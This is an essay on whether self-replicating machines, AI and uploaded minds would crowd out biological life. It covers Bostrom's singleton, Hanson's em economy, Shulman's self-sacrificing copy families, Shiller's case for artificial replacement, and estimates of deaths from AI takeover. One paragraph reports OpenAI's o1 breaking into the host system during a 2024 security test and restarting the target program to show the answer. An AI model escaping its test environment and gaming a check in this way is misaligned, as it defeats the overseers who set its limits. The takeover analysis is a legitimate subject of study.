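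He describes two ways this might happen, both involving uploads. In the first, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. It becomes possible to separate mental abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload can then hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts, a language module to express its thoughts and an executive module to run its life. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out over time. If human-like minds are the best arrangement only for brains made of neurons, the economy could end up full of complicated and intelligent processes with nobody conscious in it.

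In his second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but the most successful ones do only dull, repetitive work. Humour, love, games, music and friendship disappear because they take time that a competitor would spend working.

Bostrom thinks that people can afford such pleasures today partly because humans are badly adapted to their present circumstances. If people cared only about having descendants, men would queue to donate to sperm banks. Instead, many couples have fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult. If the population doubled every few days or faster, it would outgrow any economy, and average income would fall to about the level needed to survive. A state that promised every upload a minimum income without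 limiting copying would soon go bankrupt.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that art and play would survive as signals, the way a peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that would take fewer resources than a display. And some signals that use a lot of resources are worthless in themselves, such as ceremonies where rivals destroy their own wealth.

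These scenarios would mean the loss of what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who still do things for enjoyment. He says it wouldn't matter if machines replaced biological humans, provided they were the right kind of machines. A forest is not a eudaemonic agent, so a policy could save everything he sets out to save and still leave no DNA-based life.

Bostrom thinks it would be hard to prevent dangerous variants of minds from arising. Copying errors would be easy to prevent, but learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules would still change minds unpredictably. Some people alive now would also happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure. He therefore prefers to change which minds succeed, for example by taxing those that outsource their functions to modules and subsidising those that remain whole. The efficient modules could still do useful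 work, and most would be harmless.

He argues that only a singleton, an authority with no outside rivals or internal challengers, could keep protecting living things forever. A country that spends part of its output on leisure or nature reserves grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything. Suppose two countries start out equal. One doubles its industry every year, and the other grows by 80% a year because it puts a fifth of its possible growth into protecting living things. After 10 years the second has 26% of their combined industry, and after 20 years it has 11%. If it expects to fall behind like this, it may abandon its reserves long before anyone invades.

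Bostrom's argument is weak where it infers a loss of territory from a falling share. Small countries have survived beside much larger ones, partly through alliances and partly because conquest can use up more resources than it yields. If defence continues to take fewer resources than attack, a country that preserves its forests can become relatively poor and still keep them. If a rival a thousand times larger can take them with almost no effort, Bostrom's reasoning is much stronger. He allows that a singleton could be a stable alliance, a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. His proposal is therefore closer to a strong international treaty than the word "singleton" suggests.

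He thinks that better surveillance and lie detection could make a singleton easier to create, and that a series of disasters could persuade countries to accept one. Human societies have also tended to cooperate on larger and larger scales. A singleton's authority would be harder to enforce in space, since a distant colony could rebel for years before anyone on Earth could act. He proposes giving all colonists a basic desire to obey the law and pass it on to their descendants, and postponing large-scale settlement until this works.

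Bostrom admits that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. People couldn't flee a world dictatorship as they can flee a national one today, and there would be no rival states to outlast it or bring it down. A singleton could also destroy other life without being cruel. If it saw no value in forests, it could clear them all, whereas among rival landowners, some would probably keep a few.

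### The rest of the solar system

Machines might leave Earth alone because there is so much more elsewhere. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so the share that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of its orbit. With R for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun, that is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and orbits 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could therefore leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of the energy. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the Sun's possible use for computing, notes that the Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth.

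Yudkowsky replies that a machine civilisation would leave the gap only if it cared about something on Earth or gained something in return, however little it would lose by doing so. He compares this to the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, but Arnault wouldn't send $77 to a particular stranger unless he wanted to.

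A machine might also use only a small power supply and never build a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky argues that companies would treat such a machine as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model. During a computer-security test in 2024, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way into the system running the test and started a new copy of the program, set to display the answer. This is evidence that training on hard problems can make a system persist at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that a system would seek unlimited energy for itself.

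Nate Soares, also of MIRI, adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent machine can use both the Sun and the biosphere. He recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a day. This agrees well with the earlier estimate that all living things would provide about as much energy as panels covering the land would produce in six weeks. The gain would be small, but a machine that cared nothing for life would have no reason to refuse it. Soares also expects life to freeze if machines enclose the Sun. It might not, because collectors inside Earth's orbit would eventually re-emit most of the energy as infrared, which would still warm the planet. But plants can't live on infrared, so most would die either way.

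In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a very weak motive to spare humans might be enough to stop an AI from killing them. He guesses that killing people would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Humanity spends more than a trillionth of its income (a trillionth is about $100 a year) on all sorts of odd causes, so he thinks a mind with many different preferences might well devote that share of its resources to the species that created it. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values altogether. They disagree about how minds acquire preferences, which estimates of available resources can't resolve.

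Earth's resources matter more at the start of an expansion than at the end. Humanity's energy use would have to double a little over eight times to reach what Binder's panels could collect from all the land, and about 44 times to equal the Sun's whole output. Earth would provide almost everything the machines had at the eighth doubling, unless they had already moved into space, but only a negligible share by the forty-fourth. A 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon would need 33 doublings to match the weight of everything people have made on Earth. Much of that weight is concrete, but anyone who wanted to expand quickly would still start with the existing mines, roads and factories.

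Sparing Earth would therefore mainly delay the machines' expansion. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and require it to give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A month matters little to a civilisation planning ten billion years ahead. But if several equal machine populations are racing and each doubles every month, one that waits a month ends up half the size of the others. Greenblatt and Christiano both mention such conflict as a reason a slight preference for sparing people might not be enough to save them.

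Greenblatt also notes that saving people takes fewer resources than saving the biosphere. An AI with a weak preference for keeping humans alive could put them in a shelter and boil the oceans. At Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts per human body, everyone on Earth would need 800 gigawatts, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight the planet receives. So an AI's concern for humans could prevent human extinction without protecting whales or rainforests.

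Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that such a motive would be insufficient. Including deaths from other causes, such as the takeover itself, he guesses that a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals would kill about half of all people on average and have a 25% chance of killing everyone. He describes his notes as low-effort and speculative, and his numbers don't cover futures in which uploads hold much of the power. John Clark Levin objected in 2026 that people would fight back rather than let factories crowd them out. He expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction.

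An AI might also have reasons of its own to preserve life or remove it. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, suggests that leaving the biosphere alone may take fewer resources than destroying it and rebuilding it later, but this matters only to a machine that might want the biosphere back. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so the first might kill them as a precaution, though this would give it no reason to kill other life, such as grass. A commenter replied that guarding people would take such capable machines little effort.

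Space could also be where people lose control of the machines. In a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, recorded in Elon University's database of old predictions, Moravec said he expected companies to move robot factories to the asteroid belt, where there would be plenty of minerals and no pollution rules. A small seed colony could build everything else, including copies of itself, while the parent company on Earth stayed in charge. If the company then went bankrupt and abandoned its research division in space, he said, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines' drive to compete would lead to rapid evolution until they had turned all the local material into machines and were using all the available solar energy. He thought they would seldom fight, because fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces".

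The bankruptcy removes several limits on the machines at once. Nobody is left to send instructions or pay for parts, so only machines that need neither keep going, and courts have no owner to punish. Moravec's machines start far from any forest, but if "all available solar energy" includes the light headed for Earth, they could kill forests without landing by intercepting that light.

### People who would welcome replacement

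Everything so far assumes that people would want to stop the machines, but some philosophers and engineers think we should make way for them. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives. Derek Shiller assumes that such beings could be conscious, and that designers could spare them ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires. His argument then runs as follows:

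1. It is wrong to benefit ourselves a little at a much greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who those generations will be.
2. No clear line separates this from a duty to benefit future generations greatly when it costs us little.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live better lives than ours.
4. So we should leave those resources to them.

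Shiller rules out replacing humans through force or suicide. Instead, people would have artificial children rather than biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. This could take a long time. If every generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from eight billion to one in about 33 generations, or more than 800 years.

Shiller answers several objections to replacing humans with artificial beings. If imperfections make life meaningful, designers could include the best ones, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. He thinks creating new beings would be easier than using medicine to perfect human bodies, which nobody designed for repair, and perfected humans would still need farmland. Replacement need not reduce diversity, because artificial beings could vary more than people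 do and a few small human communities could remain.

In a footnote, Shiller says that a stronger conclusion is about as plausible: we should eliminate all animal life and give its resources to artificial beings, which would end the suffering of wild animals. *They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023), a critical blog post, discusses a related passage by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill thinks it plausible that wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing, in which case humanity's expansion has been good for them. The post raises the question of whether biological life has any place in futures built on such reasoning. Shiller's stronger conclusion does not cover plants and microbes, but they might lose their land too, since his aim is to use resources efficiently.

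Shiller concedes that his assumption about consciousness is the most reasonable part of his argument to dispute, especially if we could never know whether the new beings were conscious. If the assumption were wrong, acting on his argument would mean deliberately creating Bostrom's empty society. Suppose artificial lives would be ten times as good as ours if conscious and worth nothing otherwise. Someone who simply multiplies values by probabilities would favour replacement whenever the chance of consciousness was above 10%. Most people would want far better odds before an irreversible step, and we would lose little by waiting for more evidence if the beings could be made later. One can also reject his second step by arguing that harming people is worse than failing to give them something better. Shiller replies that this distinction is hard to apply when our choices determine who will exist.

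In *Life revolution scenario*, Hiroshi Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo propose that humans hand control of technology to a society of digital life. They base their case on survival instead of happiness, and argue that human rule is unstable for two reasons. Human brains can improve only slowly, because children have to resemble their parents, so AI will become more intelligent than its supposed rulers. And living things multiply exponentially as groups of similar individuals, which then fight over resources with ever more powerful weapons. A digital society could design each new member for a purpose, share designs freely and run only as many individuals as it needed. It would therefore use fewer resources and fight less, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

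The proposal depends on the assumption that the universal goal of life is the "survival of information". Yamakawa and Matsuo admit that they can't derive this and adopt it for lack of a promising alternative. Even if organisms pass on information, it doesn't follow that information is what matters about them. Stored copies of every genome on Earth would preserve much of that information after every organism had died.

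They expect digital life to be thrifty, but this also conflicts with another part of their argument. They doubt that AI would keep the goals humans gave it because, they say, most sufficiently intelligent beings endlessly pursue survival and resources, whatever their final goals. The same tendency would give digital beings a reason to take more land and energy than they needed, and to break any promise to look after people. Thrift would last only if no digital society could gain by abandoning it, which would again require something like Bostrom's singleton.

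Probably few people would choose either future. A comment on *On Eating the Sun* predicts that under even a vaguely democratic system, many people, probably the vast majority, would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. But a majority could protect itself only by restraining everyone able to build self-replicating machines, because a single group that agreed with Shiller, or didn't care, could release them.

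## How copying human minds would speed machine growth

A group that wanted to release self-replicating machines would need workers to run the mines, chip plants and repair shops that supported them, unless AI could already do those jobs. Fujitsu FANUC expected its 1980 plant to need 100 people to supervise the robots, so a thousand such plants would need 100,000. Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, whereas an upload would be ready to work as soon as somebody built a computer to run it. Uploads could therefore help make premise 1 true by supplying the labour that machines lack, and they could strengthen premise 3 by competing with each other for work.

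### The shortage of workers

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that engineers would learn to copy brains before they learned to program human-level intelligence. That order looks less likely now than it did in 1994, but it makes the effect of copying easiest to see. In his scenario, robots and computers help people work but can't replace them, so human labour stays valuable.

In a footnote, Hanson suggests treating output as a product of powers of labour and other capital. With textbook values for the powers, this gives

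Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. Suppose the machines double ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024, while the number of workers stays the same. Output rises only about tenfold, because there are too few people to run the extra machines. But 1,024 times as many machines wear out, so replacing them eventually takes everything the economy can spare, and growth stops. If the number of workers also rises 1,024-fold, so does output, and the next doubling is as easy as the first.

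Human beings can't multiply as fast as Binder's economy of robots and chips, which would double about once a year. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. If every child survived and had nine children at about age 25, the population would double every eleven or twelve years.

Hanson returned to the scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), which calls uploads "ems". He argues that their economy would grow much faster than ours mainly because factories could make labour as quickly as they make other capital. Uploads could also think faster than people, but he expects this to add little to growth. The cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so one upload at a thousand times human speed needs about as much hardware as a thousand uploads at human speed.

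He expects the economy to double every few weeks. Part of his evidence, quoted by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), is that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to make as many machines, of similar quality and value, as they contain. But a machine shop buys its steel, motors and electricity from other firms, so it has low closure. Binder's estimate of a year includes the suppliers, and the energy payback time of ordinary solar panels would not allow a doubling in much less than eight months. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, predicts in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, that the world economy will never double in as little as a year, because there are too many political, social and technological bottlenecks. He doesn't estimate how much each would slow growth. Uploads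 would remove the shortage of workers but would still have to wait for power stations and mines, so a doubling time of a year is easier to defend than one of a few weeks.

How suddenly this growth began would depend on which technology arrived last. If powerful enough computers came last, the first uploads would be expensive and would multiply gradually as hardware became cheaper. If brain scanning came last, many cheap computers might already exist, and many uploads could start running on them almost at once. Hanson argued in 1994 against delaying uploading, because computers would keep improving during the delay and make the change more abrupt.

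### Why wages would fall

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her skills and memories, but the original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. If wages are high enough and somebody will lend, the copy could borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings, so an upload wouldn't need to be rich to multiply.

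Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, renting a computer for an upload costs $10,000, and one lawyer thinks a copy of her could live well enough on $15,000, including the rental. Lenders can profit from funding new copies until the wage falls to $15,000. If clients' total spending on contracts stays the same, a market that employed a million lawyers at the old wage will then employ about 6.7 million. If a second, equally good lawyer would accept $12,000, her copies will take the work, and the market will employ about 8.3 million lawyers, almost all of them copies of the second lawyer.

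Only a few uploads need to accept such wages to produce this result, but there must be enough of them that they can't agree to keep wages high. A copy family with no rivals could limit its numbers and charge more, as a software company does.

If no upload had been trained in some trade, lenders could pay to train one and then copy it. If the training cost $1 million and a million copies were made, it would add only $1 to the cost of each copy. Hanson thought uploads would replace programmers before janitors, because janitors' work needs a human body. He also expected large groups of copies of the same mind to do worse in creative work because they would think alike.

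Hanson's *The Age of Em* predicts that almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware by the time people have scanned about a thousand useful workers and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Bayesian Investor's review, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether that means 1% or 50% above subsistence, and takes Hanson to be hinting at 50%. The difference matters a great deal to the uploads but little to biological workers, because computers could become so cheap that no human could live on either wage. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson gives $1 a year as an example of what an upload might earn.

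Falling wages would speed up the growth of machines. Whenever an upload can earn more than its computer costs, somebody can profit by building another computer. More computers require more chip plants, power stations and mines, which new uploads can help run. Construction stops when wages no longer cover the cost of the hardware, but resumes whenever improvements make computers cheaper.

### Selection among copy families

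As wages fell, fewer people would agree to be copied again. Hanson expected those who still agreed to be capable people who "value life even when life is hard". He thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Early uploads would have an advantage because they would already have experience and a reputation. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the thousand most productive copy families.

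Such families could take over quickly. Suppose one family doubles every 6 months, while all the others double every 12. Each year it grows fourfold and they grow twofold, so by the earlier formula for rival machine designs, the family goes from 1% of the population to half in about 6.6 years. If the population starts at a million, by then the family has grown from 10,000 to 98 million and everyone else from 990,000 to 98 million. This could happen without anyone harming the other uploads. If the family instead doubled every two weeks and the others every four, it would reach half in about six months. Among biological humans, a group that doubled every 12 years while everyone else doubled every 24 would take about 159 years to go from 1% to half.

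Copying speeds up selection because it shortens the time between generations and because copies inherit more. A human child gets half of each parent's genes and may reject the values of both, whereas a copy starts with all of the original's values, skills and memories, including those acquired last week. Lenders would speed it up further by looking for the people most likely to repay a loan instead of waiting for the others to go bankrupt. Once the families willing to work for the lowest pay had taken over, change would slow, because it would then depend on how far their members' values drifted with age and experience.

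Hanson expected selection, over many generations, to favour families of uploads that earned the highest long-term return on everything they paid for, including training, rest and new copies. Uploads who made copies simply because they liked company would become numerous for a while, then run short of money. Successful families would give up "frills" that did not make them more productive. Raising children would be a poor investment, since adults could be copied immediately. Families would also do better if they didn't mind that some copies would fail and lose their computers. Such a family would have a financial reason to build on any profitable land rather than protect a forest there.

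Alexander thinks this process might not stop at hard-working uploads. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with machines, then sells only to other companies like itself. An economy of such companies could keep building mines and factories after the last human was gone. He sees uploads who work all the time as an early stage of that economy. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that many traits Alexander expects uploads to lose are useful at work. Breaks restore concentration, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and affection helps people cooperate. He therefore expects competition to adapt these traits rather than discard them, at least early on, but gives no assurance about the long term.

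### Copies that sacrifice themselves

The researcher Carl Shulman argued that selection would favour groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) defines such a group as a superorganism. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared these groups to colonies of social insects and to the cells of a body.

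Much of their advantage would come from deleting copies freely. People work best when they are rested and interested. A group could save an upload in that state, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, so that no copy worked while tired. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also test different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, copy the best pupils for the next round and delete the rest.

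Copying would also help such groups trust their members. They could test an upload's loyalty thoroughly, save the upload, and replace each working copy with a fresh one before its values changed. Loyal copies would not multiply without permission, so a group that had developed better workers could limit their number and keep its prices up without relying on copyright law. The profits could fund more experiments.

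When wages barely cover the cost of a computer, a modest advantage is enough to eliminate competitors. Suppose a computer rents for $1,000 a year and an ordinary upload earns $1,100. A group that gets twice as much work from the same computer can pay up to $2,200 for it. Once the rent rises above $1,100, the ordinary upload can no longer afford the computer it needs to run.

A country might outlaw such groups, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them could soon have far more industry and weapons. Shulman also expects superorganisms to be more willing to fight. He imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but leads to retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members and regain its former size after three or four doublings.

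Members would need to accept deletion, and Shulman argues that some people already hold views that would let them do so. He cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer leaned the other way. Other uploads might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book in Reason, suggests that ending copies could be a huge source of conflict, though a copy with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a rebellion.

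Shulman describes two ways superorganisms could override human values. A single group could fill an army, a civil service and a police force with copies that never changed their minds, and use them to impose its aims on everyone permanently. Or several groups could compete so hard that they accepted any mental change that raised output, even if it risked insanity or the loss of everything people care about. Superorganisms might also prevent this competition. Two hostile countries could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, then return each inspector to an earlier saved state so that it couldn't take secrets home. If the treaty limited self-replicating machines, Premise 4 would be less likely to hold.

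### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, also on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that shared values help groups cooperate but thought Shulman had underestimated the effort needed to keep those values the same. The cells of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If the parts of a large group adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of resources.

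Constantly returning to one saved upload would also slow learning. If one copy spends a year designing bridges and another spends it drafting contracts, there may be no way to combine what they learned in one mind. The group would then have to delete some of that knowledge or let its members become less alike. One upload trained to be fairly good at everything would probably lose each job to a specialist.

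Hanson argued that property and contracts could provide most of the advantages Shulman described. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Copies would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other families, and extending those rights to dealings within a family would take little extra effort. He conceded that copies trained together for the same work would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, so organisations might become larger than they are now. But he saw "no coordinate-by-values free lunch" that would let them grow to the size of a civilisation.

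Hanson's objection gives good reason to doubt that a single family would run the world, but less reason to expect limits on the growth of machines. *The Age of Em* predicts that short-lived copies, which end or retire within a working day, will do most of the work at a half or a third of the usual cost. Labour can therefore become extremely cheap whether copies end out of loyalty or under a contract. If families stay small enough to compete, as Hanson expects, none can stop the others from building more machines. If Shulman's superorganisms do form, one might stop the competition, and the fate of other life would depend on what that group wanted.

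### Who would get richer

Hanson thinks cheap labour could benefit almost everyone. People would lose their wages, but anyone who owned shares, land or loans to uploads could gain more than they lost. Suppose two people each earn $40,000 a year, and one also has $200,000 in shares. When uploads arrive, both lose their jobs. If the economy then doubles every year and the shares keep pace, after five years the shareholder has $6.4 million in shares, while the other person still has nothing.

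In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, humans are like retirees, and their total wealth rises quickly even as their share of the world's wealth falls. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects to Hanson calling them "marginalized". He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalized, because they would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge.

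How long human owners stayed in charge would depend on how much of their returns they spent. Suppose humans start with 90% of all assets, everyone earns 100% a year on them, and copy families reinvest everything they earn. If humans spend half of their returns, their share of assets falls to 50% in less than eight years. If they spend a tenth, the same fall takes more than forty years. A tenth of such a large return would still be a fortune, so owners who planned ahead could keep control for a long time.

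Owning shares would not help everyone equally, because the supply of land can't double every year. If demand for energy pushed rents up as fast as share prices, shareholders could still afford food, but someone on a fixed pension could not. Hanson advises people to own a mixture of assets. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he recommends arranging assets or insurance for everybody in advance, since the change could take as little as five years once it began.

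### Keeping the peace

Rich people who do no work are tempting targets, so Hanson proposed in 1994 that uploads be brought into ordinary society as fully as possible. Short people don't revolt one night and kill all the tall people, he argued, partly because some of their best friends are tall and because they know blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore warned against banishing uploads to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

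*The Age of Em* adds that uploads might hesitate to rob humans if both relied on the same courts and financial system. Caplan calls this argument much weaker than it looks, in a passage reprinted in Hanson's *Caplan on Age of Em*. On Bet On It, he gives speed as his main reason. If uploads think a thousand times faster than humans, they live through forty 25-year generations in one calendar year. A 1% risk of war with humans in each generation compounds to a 33% risk in a year. The uploads would also have time to develop a separate identity and would greatly outnumber the humans.

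This calculation probably overstates the danger, because uploads would still have to wait for factories to build weapons, and a stable legal system might reduce the risk with each generation. But the difference in speed would also make it hard to maintain the friendships Hanson describes between humans and uploads. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute conversation with a human would last about a week. Slower uploads, including retired ones, could have human friends more easily and would share humans' interest in protecting savings.

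Integration might also fail if people mistreated the first uploads. Caplan expects people to enslave them, since most humans and their courts would not regard them as human. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect good treatment or die against their will. He also told Gizmodo that slavery brings little profit when free workers earn barely enough to live. This lack of profit would remove a motive for enslaving uploads but would not give them legal rights.

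### People and species that own nothing

The bioethicist James Hughes asked Hanson to consider the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day. They own no shares, and in Hanson's scenario almost nobody would pay for their work. Hughes wanted a guaranteed basic income and limits on copying. Hanson said he didn't oppose redistribution, and he had written in his 1994 paper that politicians would do better to tax uploads than to ban them. But he thought cheap uploads would make mass unemployment among humans unavoidable.

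Giving everyone enough to eat would soon be affordable. We earlier estimated the rent on one person's cropland at $6,000 a year. At that rate, supporting eight billion people would take about two fifths of the world's present output. After ten doublings of the economy it would take 0.04%, if rents stayed the same. The politics might be harder. The $6,000 that supports one human would run 6,000 uploads at $1 a year each, and as Hanson noted, a tax on uploads to support humans would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich if each copy counted as a person. If each copy had a vote, uploads could abolish the tax.

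Limits on copying would be hard to enforce. Hanson gives the example of John Smith, an upload who needs 10,000 workers. The hardware to run each one costs $1 a year, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. Hiring workers legally would cost him $1 million a year. Running 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would not complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer able to run an upload, in every country. Hughes agreed that enforcement would take global governance, which he favoured.

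Other species have no shares, wages or votes. Hanson expects uploads to crowd into a few dense, hot cities and leave the rest of Earth to humans, "at least for a while". He has good reason to expect dense cities, since uploads running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays. But the cities would also need power from outside. In 1994 Hanson described an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall, thinking about 260 times faster than a human and using about 16 watts. A trillion of these would use about 16 terawatts, somewhat less than humanity uses now, and Binder's panels could supply that from about 0.3% of the world's land. If the number of uploads then kept doubling, they would need all the world's land in fewer than nine doublings.

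More efficient computers would postpone this, and Hanson expects large improvements, but each halving of the power an upload needs would allow only one more doubling. Nuclear power would spare the land but add waste heat. Hanson's forecast covers only the first year or two, after which he expects something else to happen but doesn't know what. But if the economy doubled every month for just one year and its energy use grew in proportion, it would need about eleven times as much power as solar panels on all the land could supply.

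Rich humans could protect other species by buying land and leaving it alone. At the earlier price of one cent per kilowatt-hour, a hectare of forest could earn about $32,000 a year as a solar farm, so owners who kept all the world's forests would give up about as much income each year as the world economy now produces. After the economy doubled ten times, that sum would be about 0.1% of its output, though energy prices would rise as land ran short. People who owned most of the world's wealth could afford to keep the forests.

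## What uploaded people would want, and who would become one

Biological people who could afford to keep forests would also have practical reasons to do so. Trees hold soil on hillsides, insects pollinate crops, and voters would press their government to prevent food shortages. Uploads would not eat, so they would have less reason to protect the living things that food depends on. They could therefore make displacement more likely through their motives as well as how fast they multiply. But they could also make it less likely, because every upload would begin as a person who had lived among other living things and might still care about them.

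### What uploads would need from nature

An upload needs a computer, electricity, and somebody or something to maintain both. It needs no food, drinking water or oxygen. Chip plants use water for rinsing, and many data centres evaporate it for cooling, but both could use purified seawater, even from a sea with no life in it.

Uploads could also live with far more heat. If the world warmed by 15 °C, much of it would become deadly for people outdoors in summer, and most harvests would fail. Computer chips often run at 60 °C or more, so uploads could manage with bigger cooling systems. They would still want to prevent wars and floods, which damage power lines.

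Like uploaded people, robots and AI systems don't need food, so uploading matters here mainly because it changes who controls the machines. Uploaded owners of a robot economy would lack the selfish reason that biological owners have to stop the machines before the harvest fails.

As long as biological humans ran the power stations, uploads would depend indirectly on the farms that fed those workers, much as Butler's machines depended on their human servants. That dependence would protect living things only until uploads and robots could do the work themselves, at which point the machines could spread on their own and premise 1 would be true.

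Wildlife could also gain because uploads could need much less land than people do. Crops and pasture take up more than a third of the world's land. If all eight billion people uploaded and each used 16 watts, like the tiny upload Hanson described in 1994, they would use 128 gigawatts in total. Binder's panels could supply that from about 0.002% of the land, and almost all farmland could return to forest and grassland. But if the number of uploads then doubled every year, their panels would cover a third of the land after fourteen years.

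### When the machines are people

A government that wanted to stop robots from spreading could order their owners to switch them off. But uploads might have a right not to be switched off, and a right to have children might cover building computers for new copies. In that case, limiting the number of machines would also limit how many children uploads could have.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reason for such claims is that these minds could turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans can. They would also become far more numerous.

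If a hectare of forest were replaced with Binder's panels, it could power about 25,000 uploads at 16 watts each. Anyone who gives every possible upload the same weight as a living person will find it hard to justify keeping the trees. One reply is that nobody wrongs a person by never creating them, so the 25,000 uploads have no claim to the land until they exist. This reply justifies limiting new copies but not removing existing ones, so a government that delayed setting a limit would have a weaker case for protecting the forest each time the number of uploads doubled.

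Uploads would be easier to restrain than humans in one respect. If a government closed a tenth of the solar farms that powered them, the uploads could all run a tenth slower or take turns being paused, and nobody would have to die. Humans can't slow their bodies down to live on half as much food. But uploads with debts would still lose income and would probably fight the closures in court.

Their property rights are also unclear. In Chalmers's example, a scan leaves the original Dave unharmed, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers finds it natural to think that DigiDave has some rights but that Dave's possessions and friends stay with BioDave. DigiDave would then start with nothing and immediately have to earn the rent on his computer. If the scan had destroyed Dave's brain, a court would have to decide whether DigiDave was Dave and kept Dave's house, or Dave had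 died and his heirs should get it.

### An invitation to join

People may resist the machines less if they expect to become machines themselves. Moravec thought a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it listening to intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He rejected genetic engineering as a way to keep up because brains would still be made of slow neurons, and a genetically improved human would be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

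His alternative is an operation on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models that layer. The patient can press a button that temporarily puts the program in control of the layer's connections to the rest of the brain. If nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the change permanent and removes the layer, then repeats the process on each deeper layer until the skull is empty. The abandoned body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one.

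If people believed in this operation, the politics of premise 4 would change. Suppose 60% of voters favour strict limits on self-replicating machines, and a quarter of them change their minds because they hope to upload. Support for the limits falls to 45%, which is no longer a majority. These voters would only have to stop seeing the machines as rivals, and they could do that without disliking nature or other people.

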